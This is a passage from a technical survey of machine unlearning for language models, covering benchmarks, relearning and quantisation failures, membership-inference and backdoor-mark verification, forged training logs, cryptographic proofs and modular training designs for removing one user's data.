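None of the four methods Maini and colleagues tried passed the test while keeping the model useful. For Llama 2 7B, forget quality never exceeded 0.01 on the easiest task. Passing would also be a weak guarantee, because that task covers only two authors and 40 questions. With 40 ratios from each model, the two cumulative distributions can differ by up to about 30 percentage points at some value and still pass.

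MUSE uses real text, namely BBC news articles and the Harry Potter novels, and it scores methods on six criteria. Lee and colleagues measured whether a model still copies the removed text, still answers questions about it and still shows that it was in the training data. They also measured what happens to other knowledge, to larger forget sets and to repeated requests. On the news articles, the main results were:

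| Model | Copies removed text | Answers questions about it | Trace of membership (0 is ideal) | Answers questions on other news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8 | 55.2 |
| Retrained reference | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0.0 | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.2 | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent + retain training | 4.9 | 31.0 | 108.1 | 27.3 |
| NPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 24.4 | 0.0 |
| NPO + retain training | 1.2 | 54.6 | 105.8 | 40.5 |

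Apart from the trace of membership, the scores measure word overlap with the correct text on a scale of 0 to 100. The retrained reference scores 33.1 on questions about articles it never saw, so a method that scores zero has removed too much. NPO with retain training almost stopped the copying but left most of the facts. If a chat user's messages were removed this way, the model might no longer recite them but still answer questions about her illness. The NPO model also assigned the removed articles abnormally low probability, which is why its trace of membership is so large, and an observer could use this to tell that the articles had once been in the training data.

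Scores on both benchmarks rose quickly. Five months after TOFU appeared, *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reported a forget quality of 0.99 on the easiest task, and Zhang, Lin and colleagues used NPO to forget half of the invented authors with reasonable results. More recently, Chen and colleagues reported over 95% forget quality with over 90% of utility preserved. *BLADE* (2026) reports a combined score of 0.970 out of 1 on the easiest TOFU task, with Claude Opus 4.7 as judge, compared with 0.640 for NPO and 0.432 for RMU. Figures from different studies are hard to compare because their metrics and settings differ. *OpenUnlearning*, by Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, provides a shared framework for running methods and metrics together.

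### Damage to related knowledge

Unlearning tends to do more damage to knowledge that is closer to the forget set. When Maini and colleagues made Llama 2 forget ten invented authors, its answers about the other invented authors got much worse. Its answers about real authors declined less, and its general knowledge hardly changed.

In MUSE's Harry Potter test, the model had to forget the novels but keep what it had learned from a fan encyclopedia about them. The original model scored 66.9 on questions about the encyclopedia, and the retrained reference scored 74.5. NPO with retain training lowered the original model's score to 22.8, and gradient ascent with retain training lowered it to 10.7.

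The damage also varies between models. In Chen and colleagues' tests, RMU lowered Llama 3 8B's general knowledge score from 62.1% to 40.1%, but Zephyr 7B's only from 58.5% to 57.8%. So a provider can't assume that a method that did little damage to one model will do little damage to another. In the chat service's case, the knowledge most likely to be damaged is what the model knows about the user's illness, which other people ask about too.

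### Information that is still in the weights

A model can fail to produce a fact because its weights no longer hold the fact or because something prevents the model from using it. Deeb and Roger define removal through a question whose answer nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If unlearning has removed the answer, the final weights would have been no different, apart from random variation, had the true answer been the other year. In the notation of information theory,

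I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where Y is the answer, U(θ) is the unlearned model and I is the information that one gives about the other.

Nobody can calculate this for a large model, so Deeb and Roger test it by trying to bring the facts back. They made a model forget a set of unrelated facts, such as the years of historical events. They then retrained it on four fifths of those facts and asked about the remaining fifth. Knowing when one event happened doesn't help anyone to date another, so if accuracy on the remaining fifth recovers, the facts must have been in the weights all along. They measured

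recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

For facts the models had learned in their main training, the recovery rate was at least 88% for all three methods tested, which included gradient ascent with retain training and RMU. Most of the information was therefore hidden rather than removed. Deeb and Roger suggest that facts learned in a later fine-tuning phase may be easier to remove. This is encouraging for a provider that only fine-tunes on chats, but benchmarks such as TOFU, which teach the facts by fine-tuning, may therefore make methods look more robust than they are.

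An attacker can restore unlearned knowledge without training the model on related facts. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) reports that fine-tuning on ordinary web text restored a model's performance on biology questions, in most cases within 100 steps. A provider could therefore undo the unlearning by accident if it continued to train its model.

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) suggests that further training can restore forgotten material because most unlearning methods change a model's activations mainly along a few dominant directions, and such changes are easy to reverse. Changes along the minor directions last longer, and a method that targets them reduced how much the model recovered.

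Later methods have not solved the problem. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) found that brief further training raised accuracy on the forgotten WMDP questions by 27 percentage points after RMU and by 30 points after a newer variant. Most models that recovered little had lost their general abilities along with the dangerous ones. *BLADE*'s method also became less effective when its developers retrained the model on the forget set, but that test is weaker evidence because it may simply teach the facts again.

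The strongest evidence that unlearning can withstand retraining comes from *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025). Its method, JensUn, made a model forget five topics, and the team then retrained the model on two of them. After 1,000 steps, it correctly answered only 9 of 60 questions about the other three. Within a single topic, retraining on ten questions restored the answer to one of the other ten. These results are much better than Deeb and Roger's, but they are based on a few dozen questions.

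### Compression to fewer bits

Providers often compress a model before putting it into service, by storing each weight with fewer bits. This is called quantisation, and it saves memory and speeds up the model. The usual rule rounds each weight to a multiple of a step size:

Δ = max|w| / 2^(N−1)

Here N is the number of bits and max|w| is the largest weight in the group. If the largest weight is 200, the step is 25 at 4 bits and about 1.6 at 8 bits. Suppose unlearning has moved a weight from 2 to 3. At 8 bits they round to different numbers, but at 4 bits both round to zero, so the change disappears. Unlearning methods that try to protect a model's other abilities move the weights very little, so compression can undo much of the unlearning.

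Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, found that such methods left 21% of the unwanted knowledge on average at full precision and 83% at 4 bits. Scores for copying text from the Harry Potter novels show the effect:

| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Gradient ascent + penalty for changed predictions | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
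| Gradient ascent + retain training | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
| NPO + retain training | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |

Their repair was to make much larger changes to only the parts of the model most involved in the forget set. For NPO with retain training, this reduced the 4-bit copying score from 66.0 to zero, but the score on the fan encyclopedia also fell, from 53.2 to 43.2. In another case, the repair cut a model's score on a test of truthful answers to almost zero.

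Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, proposed adapters instead. An adapter can learn in larger steps without damaging the rest of the model, so its changes should be big enough to survive rounding. The team merged each adapter into the weights before compressing them to 4 bits. For NPO with retain training, adapters raised the 4-bit score on the fan encyclopedia from 50.2 to 58.1 and halved the copying score from 41.2 to 20.3. However, the versions without adapters mostly did not regain the text at 4 bits either. Without an adapter, the same method scored 54.6 for copying before compression, so it had forgotten only part of the novels. The study is therefore good evidence that adapters help a model keep its abilities under compression, but weak evidence that they stop removed text from returning. On the news articles, even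 the versions with adapters still copied a good deal.

Some newer methods withstand compression better. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports a copying score of 0.9 on the novels both before and after 4-bit compression, while the score for a variant of NPO rose from zero to 71.3. *KUDA* (2026), which alters activations, also kept its effect at 4 bits, with some loss of general ability. JensUn's model answered none of the questions it was trained to forget.

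A model can still hold information after unlearning, even if compressing the model does not bring that information back. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) reports a test in which gradient ascent reduced a model's score on the forget set from 78.9 to zero. Neither 4-bit compression nor reworded prompts restored the score, but further training brought it back to 78.2.

### Filters on outputs

A provider can also leave the weights unchanged and filter the answers. A program can block any reply containing the user's phone number, or the provider can add to each prompt rules that tell the model what to refuse, as *ICCU* (2026) proposes. A filter works as soon as the provider installs it, doesn't damage the model's other knowledge, and is unaffected by compression or further training.

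But a filter needs to know what to block. Zhang, Wang and colleagues object that filtering does not fully protect privacy because the provider has to keep the sensitive data. Storing only a hash of the phone number, a short code calculated from it, would not help much, since a computer can try all ten billion ten-digit numbers. A filter may also miss a number written out in words, and it is useless once someone has a copy of the weights. Maini and colleagues likewise conclude that steering a model through its prompt gives no real privacy under the right to be forgotten.

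Some methods combine the outputs of two models. "Who's Harry Potter", which Lee and colleagues included in MUSE, lowers the probability of words that a second model, trained further on the forget set, favours:

p_new = p − α(p_extra − p)

The provider has to keep that second model, which has memorised the unwanted text even more thoroughly than the first.

Unlearning is more similar to these filters than it seems. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* concludes from its experiments that the methods it tested teach the model a kind of filter. This filter is built into the weights, so any copy of the weights includes it, but a short fine-tuning run can remove it.

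### Many requests, one after another

A chat service receives deletion requests continually, and each unlearning run starts from the model that the previous one left. In the MUSE benchmark, Lee and colleagues split a set of news articles into four requests and handled them in turn, and the model's other knowledge deteriorated with each one. It also deteriorated when they enlarged the forget set from 0.8 to 3.3 million tokens, which is equivalent to the chats of 80 and 330 users at 10,000 tokens each. But the smaller forget set was already a third of the fine-tuning data. A service with a million users would be removing a much smaller share, so the damage may be less severe.

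*FIT to Forget* (2026) reports a rapid decline after 25 requests with gradient ascent. If the chat provider handled its requests in monthly batches, it would reach 25 batches in about two years. Waiting longer between batches would conflict with the GDPR's one-month deadline, if that deadline applies to weights.

*Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (2026) found that, at a similar level of forgetting, handling requests one after another damaged the model more than the combined damage from applying each request separately to the original model. Earlier runs may already have partly erased the material a new request concerns, and a method that unlearns as strongly as before then removes too much.

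Changes that protect a model's retained knowledge tend to weaken the forgetting. In *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026), a model unlearned with a variant of NPO lost 37.1% of its retained knowledge over four deletion requests. Adding a term that keeps the activations for removed and retained text apart cut the loss to 3.0%, but the forgetting score fell from 0.839 to 0.604. Overall results after four requests were about equal with and without the term. With a weaker version of the term, the model collapsed at the third request. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) describes a method that constrains each update so that it does not disturb earlier ones, without needing the data already deleted. It reports better utility than competing methods, with no loss of forgetting, on TOFU and one other benchmark.

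### When stopping reproduction is enough

Defenders of approximate unlearning reply that many people don't need the information removed in Deeb and Roger's sense. A novelist may mainly want the model to stop reproducing her book, and MUSE shows that most methods can greatly reduce copying. Maini and colleagues add that the people most likely to ask for deletion are private individuals who appear in few documents, so forgetting them should do less harm to the model than forgetting a celebrity.

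The attacks also require access that most users don't have. Someone who chats with a model on the provider's servers can't retrain or compress its weights. The provider can test the compressed version it deploys and refuse to let customers fine-tune the model. Under those conditions, hiding a phone number well may protect its owner in practice.

This argument is reasonable for a hosted chat service, where approximate unlearning could serve as a stopgap. The provider in the earlier example could suppress the user's data within weeks and leave it out of the next yearly model, so the data would be hard to reach during the fifteen months that the old weights remained in use. The provider would have to repeat its tests after any further training, and the user would have to trust those tests, which a provider can cheat. The argument is much weaker for published weights, because anyone can download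 them and run the 100 steps of fine-tuning. It is also weak for a user who objects to the company holding her data at all. She would need retraining, or a model designed from the start so that the provider can remove the part trained on her data.

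## Checking that a model has forgotten

A user who asks a provider to remove her chats from a model cannot inspect it to check whether the provider has complied. The provider has reasons to do nothing, because retraining costs money and unlearning can make the model worse. Some evidence requires only the model's answers, which any customer can get. Other evidence requires its activations, the training log or a cryptographic proof that only the provider can produce.

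### Membership inference

Membership inference works because models usually assign a lower loss to text they have trained on. After unlearning, the tester tries to tell whether a model trained on a record and then unlearned it, or never saw it. If the tester can do no better than guess, the unlearned model matches the retrained reference on this record.

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, tailor the test to each record:

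1. The tester trains many extra models, called shadow models. Some never see the record, while others train on it and then unlearn it.
2. The tester measures the loss on the record in every shadow model and fits a bell curve to each group.
3. The tester measures the loss in the provider's model and calculates which curve it fits better.

The probability that the provider's model once trained on the record is

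N(o; μ₁, σ₁) / [N(o; μ₁, σ₁) + N(o; μ₀, σ₀)]

where o is the loss in the provider's model, and N is the height of a bell curve with average μ and standard deviation σ. The subscript 1 marks the models that unlearned the record, and 0 marks those that never saw it.

Suppose the loss on one of the user's chats averages 3.0 in the models that never saw it and 2.6 in those that unlearned it, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in both groups. The provider's model has a loss of 2.7, which is half a standard deviation from 2.6 and one and a half from 3.0. The heights of the two groups' normal curves at 2.7 are in the ratio 0.88 to 0.32, so the probability that the model unlearned the chat is 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.32), or 73%. Over many such models, the tester would be right 84% of the time.

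With perfect unlearning the curves would coincide, and the tester would be right half the time. If unlearning pushed the loss up to 5.0, the curves would hardly overlap and the tester would almost always be right. Models that had unlearned news articles with NPO were detectable for this reason.

### Why an average misleads

Many studies of unlearning save compute by testing every record with the same rule, such as a single loss threshold. But some records are harder to predict than others. A polite greeting has a low loss even in a model that never trained on it, while an unusual phone number can have a high loss in a model that did.

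A single average over all records can hide failures for individual users. Suppose 100 users ask for deletion. The tester can only guess for 98 of them but is always right for the other two. The average accuracy is 51%, which looks like nearly perfect unlearning, although two people have no protection.

Hayes and colleagues compared single-rule and tailored tests using 256 image classifiers, each trained on a random half of the CIFAR-10 images. They made 10,240 unlearned models from these classifiers by removing different sets of 200 images. Before unlearning, both tests were right more than 78% of the time. After the two best unlearning methods, the single-rule test was right less than 55% of the time, while the tailored test's advantage over guessing was two to three times as large.

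With every method, some images became easier to identify after unlearning than before. Gradient ascent with retain training also made nearly 70% of the images that stayed in the training data easier to identify, probably because the extra training on those images strengthened the model's memory of them. One user's deletion request can therefore make the remaining users' data easier to identify.

The same team fine-tuned PaLM 2, a Google language model, on 1,000 ordinary question-and-answer pairs and 300 of its own, which contained random strings, invented personal details or false answers. The model memorised all 300 and then had to unlearn one group at a time. For the personal details and the false answers, the tailored test stayed at least 80% accurate. The random strings were hardest to identify after two passes of unlearning. Further passes raised the model's loss on them so much that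 they became easy to identify again.

A model forgets different records at different speeds, so no single stopping point works for all of them. Hayes and colleagues tried to stop unlearning each record once the model's loss on it reached that of a model trained without it. The loss on many of these records kept rising because unlearning the remaining records affected them too, and the test was still right more than 75% of the time.

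The tailored test needs the training program, the unlearning program, similar data and enough computing power to train dozens of models. The provider has all of these, and an auditor could run the test with the provider's help, but the user could not. Training 20 shadow models, the number used for PaLM 2, would cost the chat provider about $116,000 at the earlier estimate of $5,800 per run. The provider could use the same models to test many users' chats if it trained each model on a random half of those chats.

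Even then, the test may be wrong about a single model. For one CIFAR-10 image, Hayes and colleagues made 100 unlearned models that differed only in the order of the training data. The test's average confidence that these models had trained on the image was more than 90%, yet it was wrong about ten of them. The test is better for rating an unlearning procedure than for judging a single model.

A membership test can also wrongly indicate that a model was trained on the forget set. If the forget set contains easier text than the comparison set, even a model retrained without it will seem to have been trained on it. Tanya Matanda, in *A Cryptographic Framework for Evaluating Machine Unlearning*, summarises a remedy by Tu, Hu and Ma: run the test twice, swapping the two sets the second time, and average the results. Suppose the test labels 60% of the forget set and 50% of the comparison set as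 "trained", although the model was trained on neither. The apparent advantage of ten points becomes minus ten after the swap, so the average is zero.

### Marking data in advance

A user can avoid training shadow models if she marks her data before the provider trains on it. The usual mark is a backdoor, which pairs a secret trigger with an unexpected answer. In several chats, for example, she could get the assistant to reply "Lisbon" whenever she writes "violet anvil". After training, she sends the trigger to the new model. If a model trained without her chats would reply "Lisbon" once in 100 tries, the chance of it doing so three times in a row is one in a million. After her deletion request, the reply should become rare again. She needs only ordinary access to the service.

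*TruVRF* (2024) points out that this check becomes less accurate if the provider uses a defence against backdoors, and that defences applied during training should remove the mark altogether. A provider may have good reason to use these defences, because attackers can use the same kind of mark to sabotage a model.

A model can also forget the mark but retain the chats. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *SMS* that marked samples and genuine ones are separate records. Full retraining removes both, but approximate methods make the model forget the marked samples much faster than the genuine ones. The model could stop saying "Lisbon" and still retain what the user wrote about her illness.

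Their own method, self-supervised model seeding, puts the mark inside the genuine records:

1. The user generates a secret seed and embeds it in each of her records, without changing the label that the model should learn. In a picture of a handwritten digit, the seed could be a pattern of N bright pixels.
2. The provider trains the model on its normal task and, at the same time, on a second task that makes it encode each whole record, including the seed.
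3. The user trains a small program, the verifier, to recognise her seed in the model's outputs.
4. After her deletion request, the verifier should no longer find it.

The verifier must find the right seed, and reject a wrong one, with probability at least 1 − c^(−N), where c is greater than 1. With c = 2 and N = 10, this probability is 99.9%. A larger N makes the check more reliable but also makes the seed easier for the provider to notice. Wang, Zhang and colleagues report that the method works for exact and approximate unlearning on three datasets, and that it harms the model less than backdoors do.

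The scheme's weak point is that the provider has to run the seeding task. The scheme assumes that the provider trains honestly and cheats only when it should delete, but a provider that planned to ignore deletion requests could decline to offer it. Users also cannot mark chats that the provider has already trained on.

### Different data, same weights

An auditor with more access could ask for a training log called a proof of learning, which contains the model's checkpoints, the batch of data used at each step and the training settings. The auditor repeats a step of its choice and checks that the result matches the next checkpoint within a small tolerance. To prove that it had retrained without the user's chats, the provider would hand over a log in which no batch contains them.

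Thudi, Jia and colleagues showed in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) how a provider could fake such a log without retraining. Each training step depends only on the average gradient of a batch, and different batches can have the same average. In a model with one weight, for example, two texts with gradients of 0.4 and 0.2 have an average of 0.3. Two other texts with gradients of 0.1 and 0.5 have the same average, so they produce the same step. The provider can keep its old checkpoints and replace the first pair with the second in the log, which researchers call forging.

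With many weights, the replacement has to match on all of them at once, at least approximately. Large batches make this easier because their averages vary less. If the gradients of single texts have a total variance of σ², the average of b of them lies at least a distance ε from the overall mean with probability at most

σ² / (bε²)

With σ² = 1 and ε = 0.1, this limit is 10% for a batch of 1,000 texts and 1% for a batch of 10,000. Any two batches within ε of the mean are within 2ε of each other, so either could replace the other.

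Thudi and colleagues tried this on a small network that reads handwritten digits. For steps that had used a particular image, they drew random batches without it and kept the one that produced a model closest to the recorded checkpoint. With batches of 1,000 images, the distance between the two was about one millionth.

The same weights can therefore result from training with or without the user's chats, so nobody can prove deletion from the weights alone. Thudi and colleagues conclude that an auditor could check only a provider's claim that it ran a particular procedure. This agrees with the definitions of exact unlearning and certified removal, which compare procedures rather than single models.

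Later work disputes how easily a provider could forge a log. Honest repetitions of the same training step differ slightly because computers may add the same numbers in different orders, which changes the rounding. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) measured these differences for several kinds of network, including transformers, the type used in language models, and found that existing forging methods left errors often several orders of magnitude larger. An auditor who sets the tolerance no higher than the honest differences would catch such forgeries.

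Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, add a mathematical reason to expect this. Under mild assumptions, the share of possible data that could replace a given record shrinks in proportion to

ε^((d−r)/2)

where ε is the error that the auditor tolerates, d is the number of dimensions in a record and r is a smaller number that depends on the model. With ε = 0.01 and d − r = 20, the factor is 10⁻²⁰. A forger would have to use very unusual data, which statistical tests on the batches could reveal.

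These replies support audits of the full log, but they don't make the weights alone more informative. A full audit also requires the auditor to see every batch, including other users' chats, and the provider to store the checkpoints. For a model with 70 billion weights, each checkpoint takes 140 gigabytes, so saving one at each of 10,000 steps would take 1.4 petabytes.

### Answers that pass without unlearning

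Any check based on a model's answers is also weak because the provider controls those answers. Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, built two ways to exploit this in image classifiers. For individual records, they put a gate in front of the model with a list of the records that people have asked to delete. When a query matches a listed record, the gate returns the model's answer to another picture of the same class that it never trained on. All other queries go to the unchanged model. For a whole class, such as every photograph of one person, they retrained only the last layer so that the model seemed unsure about that class.

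Three checks on these models measured accuracy on the deleted records, membership inference, and the difference between the answers before and after deletion. Faked deletions of classes passed 97.0% of the time, and faked deletions of records passed 97.7% of the time. The strictest check caught fewer than 6% of the fakes.

The gate matches only exact copies, so a tester who altered a few pixels or words would reach the unchanged model. But a provider could make the gate match similar queries too.

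The team's own check, representation unlearning verification (RUV), looks at activations instead. The auditor runs the original and the unlearned model on the deleted records and on an equal number of retained ones, and compares four things for each record:

- which units respond to it;
- how far its activations as a whole have moved;
- whether the same reference records are still its nearest neighbours;
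- how closely it still resembles other records of its class.

Any further training shifts activations, so RUV counts only how much more they shift for deleted records than for retained ones. To estimate how large a difference chance could produce, it shuffles the labels "deleted" and "retained" many times and repeats the calculation each time. A model passes if at least two of the four measures exceed what chance explains.

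RUV accepted 98.9% of genuine class deletions and rejected 99.5% of fake ones. For record deletions, it accepted 94.9% of genuine ones and rejected 99.8% of fakes. The method in *TruVRF*, which examines gradients, rejected about 16% of fake class deletions and 80% of fake record deletions. RUV took only 4.4 seconds on a small classifier.

A provider that removes only some of the records in a request has a better chance of passing the check. When Zhou and colleagues removed three quarters of the records, RUV accepted the result 65% of the time. When they removed one quarter, it accepted the result 4% of the time.

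The auditor needs software that exposes the activations of both models, but not the weights or the training log. RUV assumes that this software reports the activations faithfully. The provider must also keep the old model until the check is over. The evidence so far covers image classifiers, mostly with 10% of the training data removed at once. One user among a million would leave a much fainter trace.

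RUV also detects change, which can happen without removal. RMU, which replaces a language model's activations on unwanted text with noise, might well pass such a check, yet Deeb and Roger recovered most of the facts it had suppressed.

### Proofs of the computation

If weights, answers and activations are all indirect evidence, the alternative is to prove what the provider did. Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues (2022), in *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning*, gave the first cryptographic definition of such a proof. In the chat service it would work like this:

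1. The provider commits to its training data and its weights. It publishes short values that fix both without revealing them.
2. It proves that running the agreed training program on the committed data produced the committed weights.
3. When the user asks for deletion, the provider removes her records, updates the model, commits to the new data and weights, and proves that it carried out the update as agreed.
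4. It also proves to her that her records are not in the new data. Later updates need the same proof, so that the provider can't quietly put them back.

To make these proofs, software rewrites the training computation as a long list of simple equations. The provider proves that it knows numbers that satisfy all of them. In the zero-knowledge versions, the proof reveals nothing else, so the user learns nothing about other people's chats. A cheating provider with realistic computing power has only a negligible chance of proving a false statement. Checking a proof takes far less work than repeating the training.

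Eisenhofer and colleagues built a working version for linear models and small neural networks, using retraining and two approximate methods. With an approximate method such as gradient ascent, even a valid proof establishes only that the provider ran the method, not that the user's information is gone from the weights.

In *zkUnlearner*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) have the provider prove that it fully retrained the model. The provider attaches a bit to every item of training data and commits cryptographically to the table of bits. The proof's equations combine each item with its bit, so switching off the bit blanks out the item in every training step. When a user asks for deletion, the provider switches off the bits for that user's data, retrains and publishes a new proof. The table stays hidden, so nobody else learns which items the provider removed or how many.

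zkUnlearner also makes forging harder by picking batches with a verifiable random function, which produces random numbers that the provider can't influence and anyone can check. With 1,024 records, a provider that chose its own batches of ten could search 3.3 × 10²³ combinations for a suitable substitute batch. With zkUnlearner, there are only 103 batches to search in each pass through the data.

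Randomness does not help if the data contains a near-copy of the deleted record, such as the same text pasted by another user. For this case, the provider also proves, for each record in a batch, whether its gradient is suspiciously close to that of the deleted record. Wang, Wu and colleagues do not settle what to do when a near-copy is found. Removing it would override the wishes of the person who supplied it, and malicious users could exploit such a rule to remove other people's data.

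They tested one training step on a network with four inputs, four hidden units and four outputs, about 40 weights in all. Other researchers have made proofs work for language models by proving less. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) covers training in which only an adapter changes. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves only the loss of a committed model on text that an auditor chooses, not the training itself. *zkLLMPoT* also cites an earlier system, Kaizen, that proves full training steps for an image network.

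| System | What it proves | Model | Time to make the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkUnlearner | One retraining step on 50 records | About 40 weights | 0.94 seconds |
| Kaizen | One full training step | VGG-11, an image network | About 15 minutes |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | One step of adapter training | Adapter on a language model | 17 to 31 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT | Loss on chosen text | 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights | 41 to 59 seconds |
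| zkLLMPoT | Loss on chosen text | 13 billion weights | 131 seconds |

Checking a proof takes half a second or less in three of the four systems. Liang and colleagues give no figure for the fourth, Kaizen. Making a proof takes much longer. At Kaizen's speed, proving a run of 10,000 steps would take 104 days. Proving the same number of adapter steps would take about two days at the faster setting, but if each step covers 2,048 tokens, those steps amount to the chats of only 2,000 users. Proving training on all million users' chats would take one machine 2.6 years, or 1,000 machines about a day. Proofs of adapter training are therefore expensive but possible for a chat provider, while proofs of training a whole large model remain out of reach.

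Liang and colleagues' less compute-intensive proof can give an auditor a trustworthy loss for a membership test. The provider commits to its weights before the auditor chooses the text, which could be the user's chat. Because the proof covers the calculation from the weights to the loss, a gate in front of the model can't alter the result. The auditor still needs shadow models to judge whether the loss is suspicious, and can't tell from it what data the provider trained on.

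### What a proof leaves open

A proof of unlearning covers only the data and model the provider has declared. It can't rule out a second copy of the old weights, just as a signed statement that a key was deleted can't rule out a second copy of the key. It also doesn't cover models the provider never mentioned, such as an abuse filter trained on the same chats or a smaller model trained on the old model's answers. If the provider fine-tunes a base model, the proof starts from the base model's weights and doesn't cover how the base model was trained.

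The user also needs to know that the model answering her is the one in the proof. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes separate proofs that a committed model produced a particular output. Without them, a provider could prove the deletion on one model and keep serving another.

Eisenhofer and colleagues leave one way of cheating outside their definition, in which the provider deletes a user's chat and then adds the same text back under an invented account. A public log of everything that enters the training data would reveal the match but wouldn't prove cheating, because another user might have honestly submitted the same text.

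Some proof systems also depend on someone destroying a secret. zkUnlearner uses Groth16, whose setup generates secret numbers that let anyone who keeps them forge proofs. The user would have to trust that somebody had destroyed them, much as she trusts a provider to destroy her encryption key.

### Comparing the models before and after

As Grasshoff and colleagues warn, comparing a model before and after a deletion can reveal the deleted record. Take a model with one weight, the average income of the people in its data. With five people the average is €40,000. One of them asks for deletion, and the provider retrains exactly on the other four, which gives €35,000. Anyone who knows both averages and the number of people can work out her income:

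5 × 40,000 − 4 × 35,000 = €60,000

The retraining was exact, and the new model on its own contains nothing about her.

Certified removal has the same gap. Guo and colleagues' method moves the weights of a linear classifier from w* to w* + H⁻¹Δ, where Δ is the deleted record's contribution. Someone with both sets of weights can subtract one from the other and multiply by H to recover Δ. In a standard linear classifier, Δ is the record multiplied by a single number, plus a known term for the penalty on large weights. The random tilt that Guo and colleagues add during training doesn't prevent this, because it affects both sets of weights equally and cancels out. The observer needs H, which depends on the remaining data, but could estimate it from similar data.

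There is no such formula for a language model, but an observer can compare the losses of two versions of the model. If the loss on most sentences differs by about 0.1 and the loss on one sentence about the user's illness jumps from 1.2 to 6.0, the provider has probably deleted that sentence. The observer must already have the sentence to test it, so this works best for confirming a suspicion or choosing among a few candidates. The observer could also guess a phone number digit by digit if the old model had memorised it.

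This conflicts with some of the checks. RUV requires an auditor to run both models, and the auditor could make the same comparison for every deleted record. The provider can limit the risk by letting the auditor work only on its own systems, deleting the old weights immediately afterwards and handling requests in large batches. It can't limit the risk this way for published weights, because anyone may have kept the earlier version.

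Differential privacy protects against the comparison. If the provider trained the first model with a user-level guarantee of ε = 0.5 and a negligible δ, and then retrained from scratch without the user, an observer could learn nothing more from the second model about whether she had been in the data. The earlier limit of about 62% correct guesses would still hold for someone who had both versions.

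## Training a model in removable parts

Removal is hard to carry out and hard to check because ordinary training lets every text change every weight. A provider can instead decide, before training, which weights each source may change. A source is a unit of training data that may have to be removed together, such as one user's chats, a book or everything from one publisher. The provider can then remove a source by switching off or deleting its weights. Sharding makes each removable part a separate model, whereas newer designs build the parts into one model so that training on one source can also benefit from the others.

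### One module for each source

Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feedforward network, which then processes each token separately. In *DEMix Layers*, Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues (2021) replaced every feedforward network with eight, called experts, one for each kind of text in their training data. Each text changed only the expert for its kind, such as the legal expert for court opinions, but all texts changed the attention weights and the embeddings, the numbers that represent each token. When the finished model receives text of an unknown kind, it weights the experts by how well each has predicted the text so far.

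To remove a kind of text, the provider disables its expert. Gururangan and colleagues compared the result with a model retrained without that text. They measured perplexity, which is e^L for an average loss of L. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is as unsure as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words. After a perfect removal, the last two columns would match:

| Text | Expert in use | Expert disabled | Retrained without the text |
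|---|---|---|---|
| Court opinions | 8.9 | 20.9 | 22.7 |
| Medical papers | 12.4 | 18.6 | 21.9 |
| News articles | 18.9 | 26.7 | 25.0 |
| Average of all eight kinds | 18.2 | 28.5 | 30.6 |

Disabling an expert had most of the effect of retraining the model without that expert's data. But on medical papers, the model with its medical expert disabled still predicted text better than a model that had never trained on them, presumably because the shared weights had also learned from those papers. The comparison is rough, since the retrained models trained on old books in place of the missing text. Gururangan and colleagues offer no guarantee that disabling an expert makes the model forget the source.

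Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, closed this gap by freezing everything that the sources share:

1. A developer trains a model on public text. Theirs had 7 billion weights and read a trillion tokens.
2. Each data owner takes a copy, freezes it and adds a second set of feedforward networks. The owner trains only this new module, on its own data.
3. The owner also trains a router entry, a list of numbers that describes the text the module suits.
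4. The developer combines the modules and entries into one model. For each token, in each layer, the router compares the entries with the token's activations and uses the four modules that match best.

Owners never hand over their data. The developer removes a source by deleting its module and its router entry. The removal is complete because no other weights were trained on that data, but it doesn't cover anything in the public text.

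Adding seven data sets to the public one raised FlexOlmo's average score on 31 tests from 42.4 to 52.4. A smaller version with three added sets scored 47.8. A similar model trained on all the data together scored 46.3 with the same amount of computation and 51.5 with twice as much. Disabling the news module made the model worse at writing news and left its other scores largely unchanged.

While a module is in place, people can extract some of its training data. Shi and colleagues gave each model the first 32 tokens of 10,000 mathematical documents and tried ten times to get the rest. They recovered 0.7% of the documents from FlexOlmo, 1.6% from a model trained on the public text and then only on the mathematics, and 0.1% from the public model, which was not trained on the documents. For private data, they recommend training the module with differential privacy.

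A FlexOlmo module has about 4.3 billion weights. Storing a separate module for each of a million users would take 8.6 petabytes, and one user's 10,000 tokens are far too few to train a module of that size.

### Steering updates into chosen weights

Gradient routing keeps the model in one piece and controls only which weights a text can change. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, run each text through the whole model as usual, then block part of the gradient on its way back. In its simplest form, a training step becomes

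θ_new = θ_old − η · m · ∇L(θ_old)

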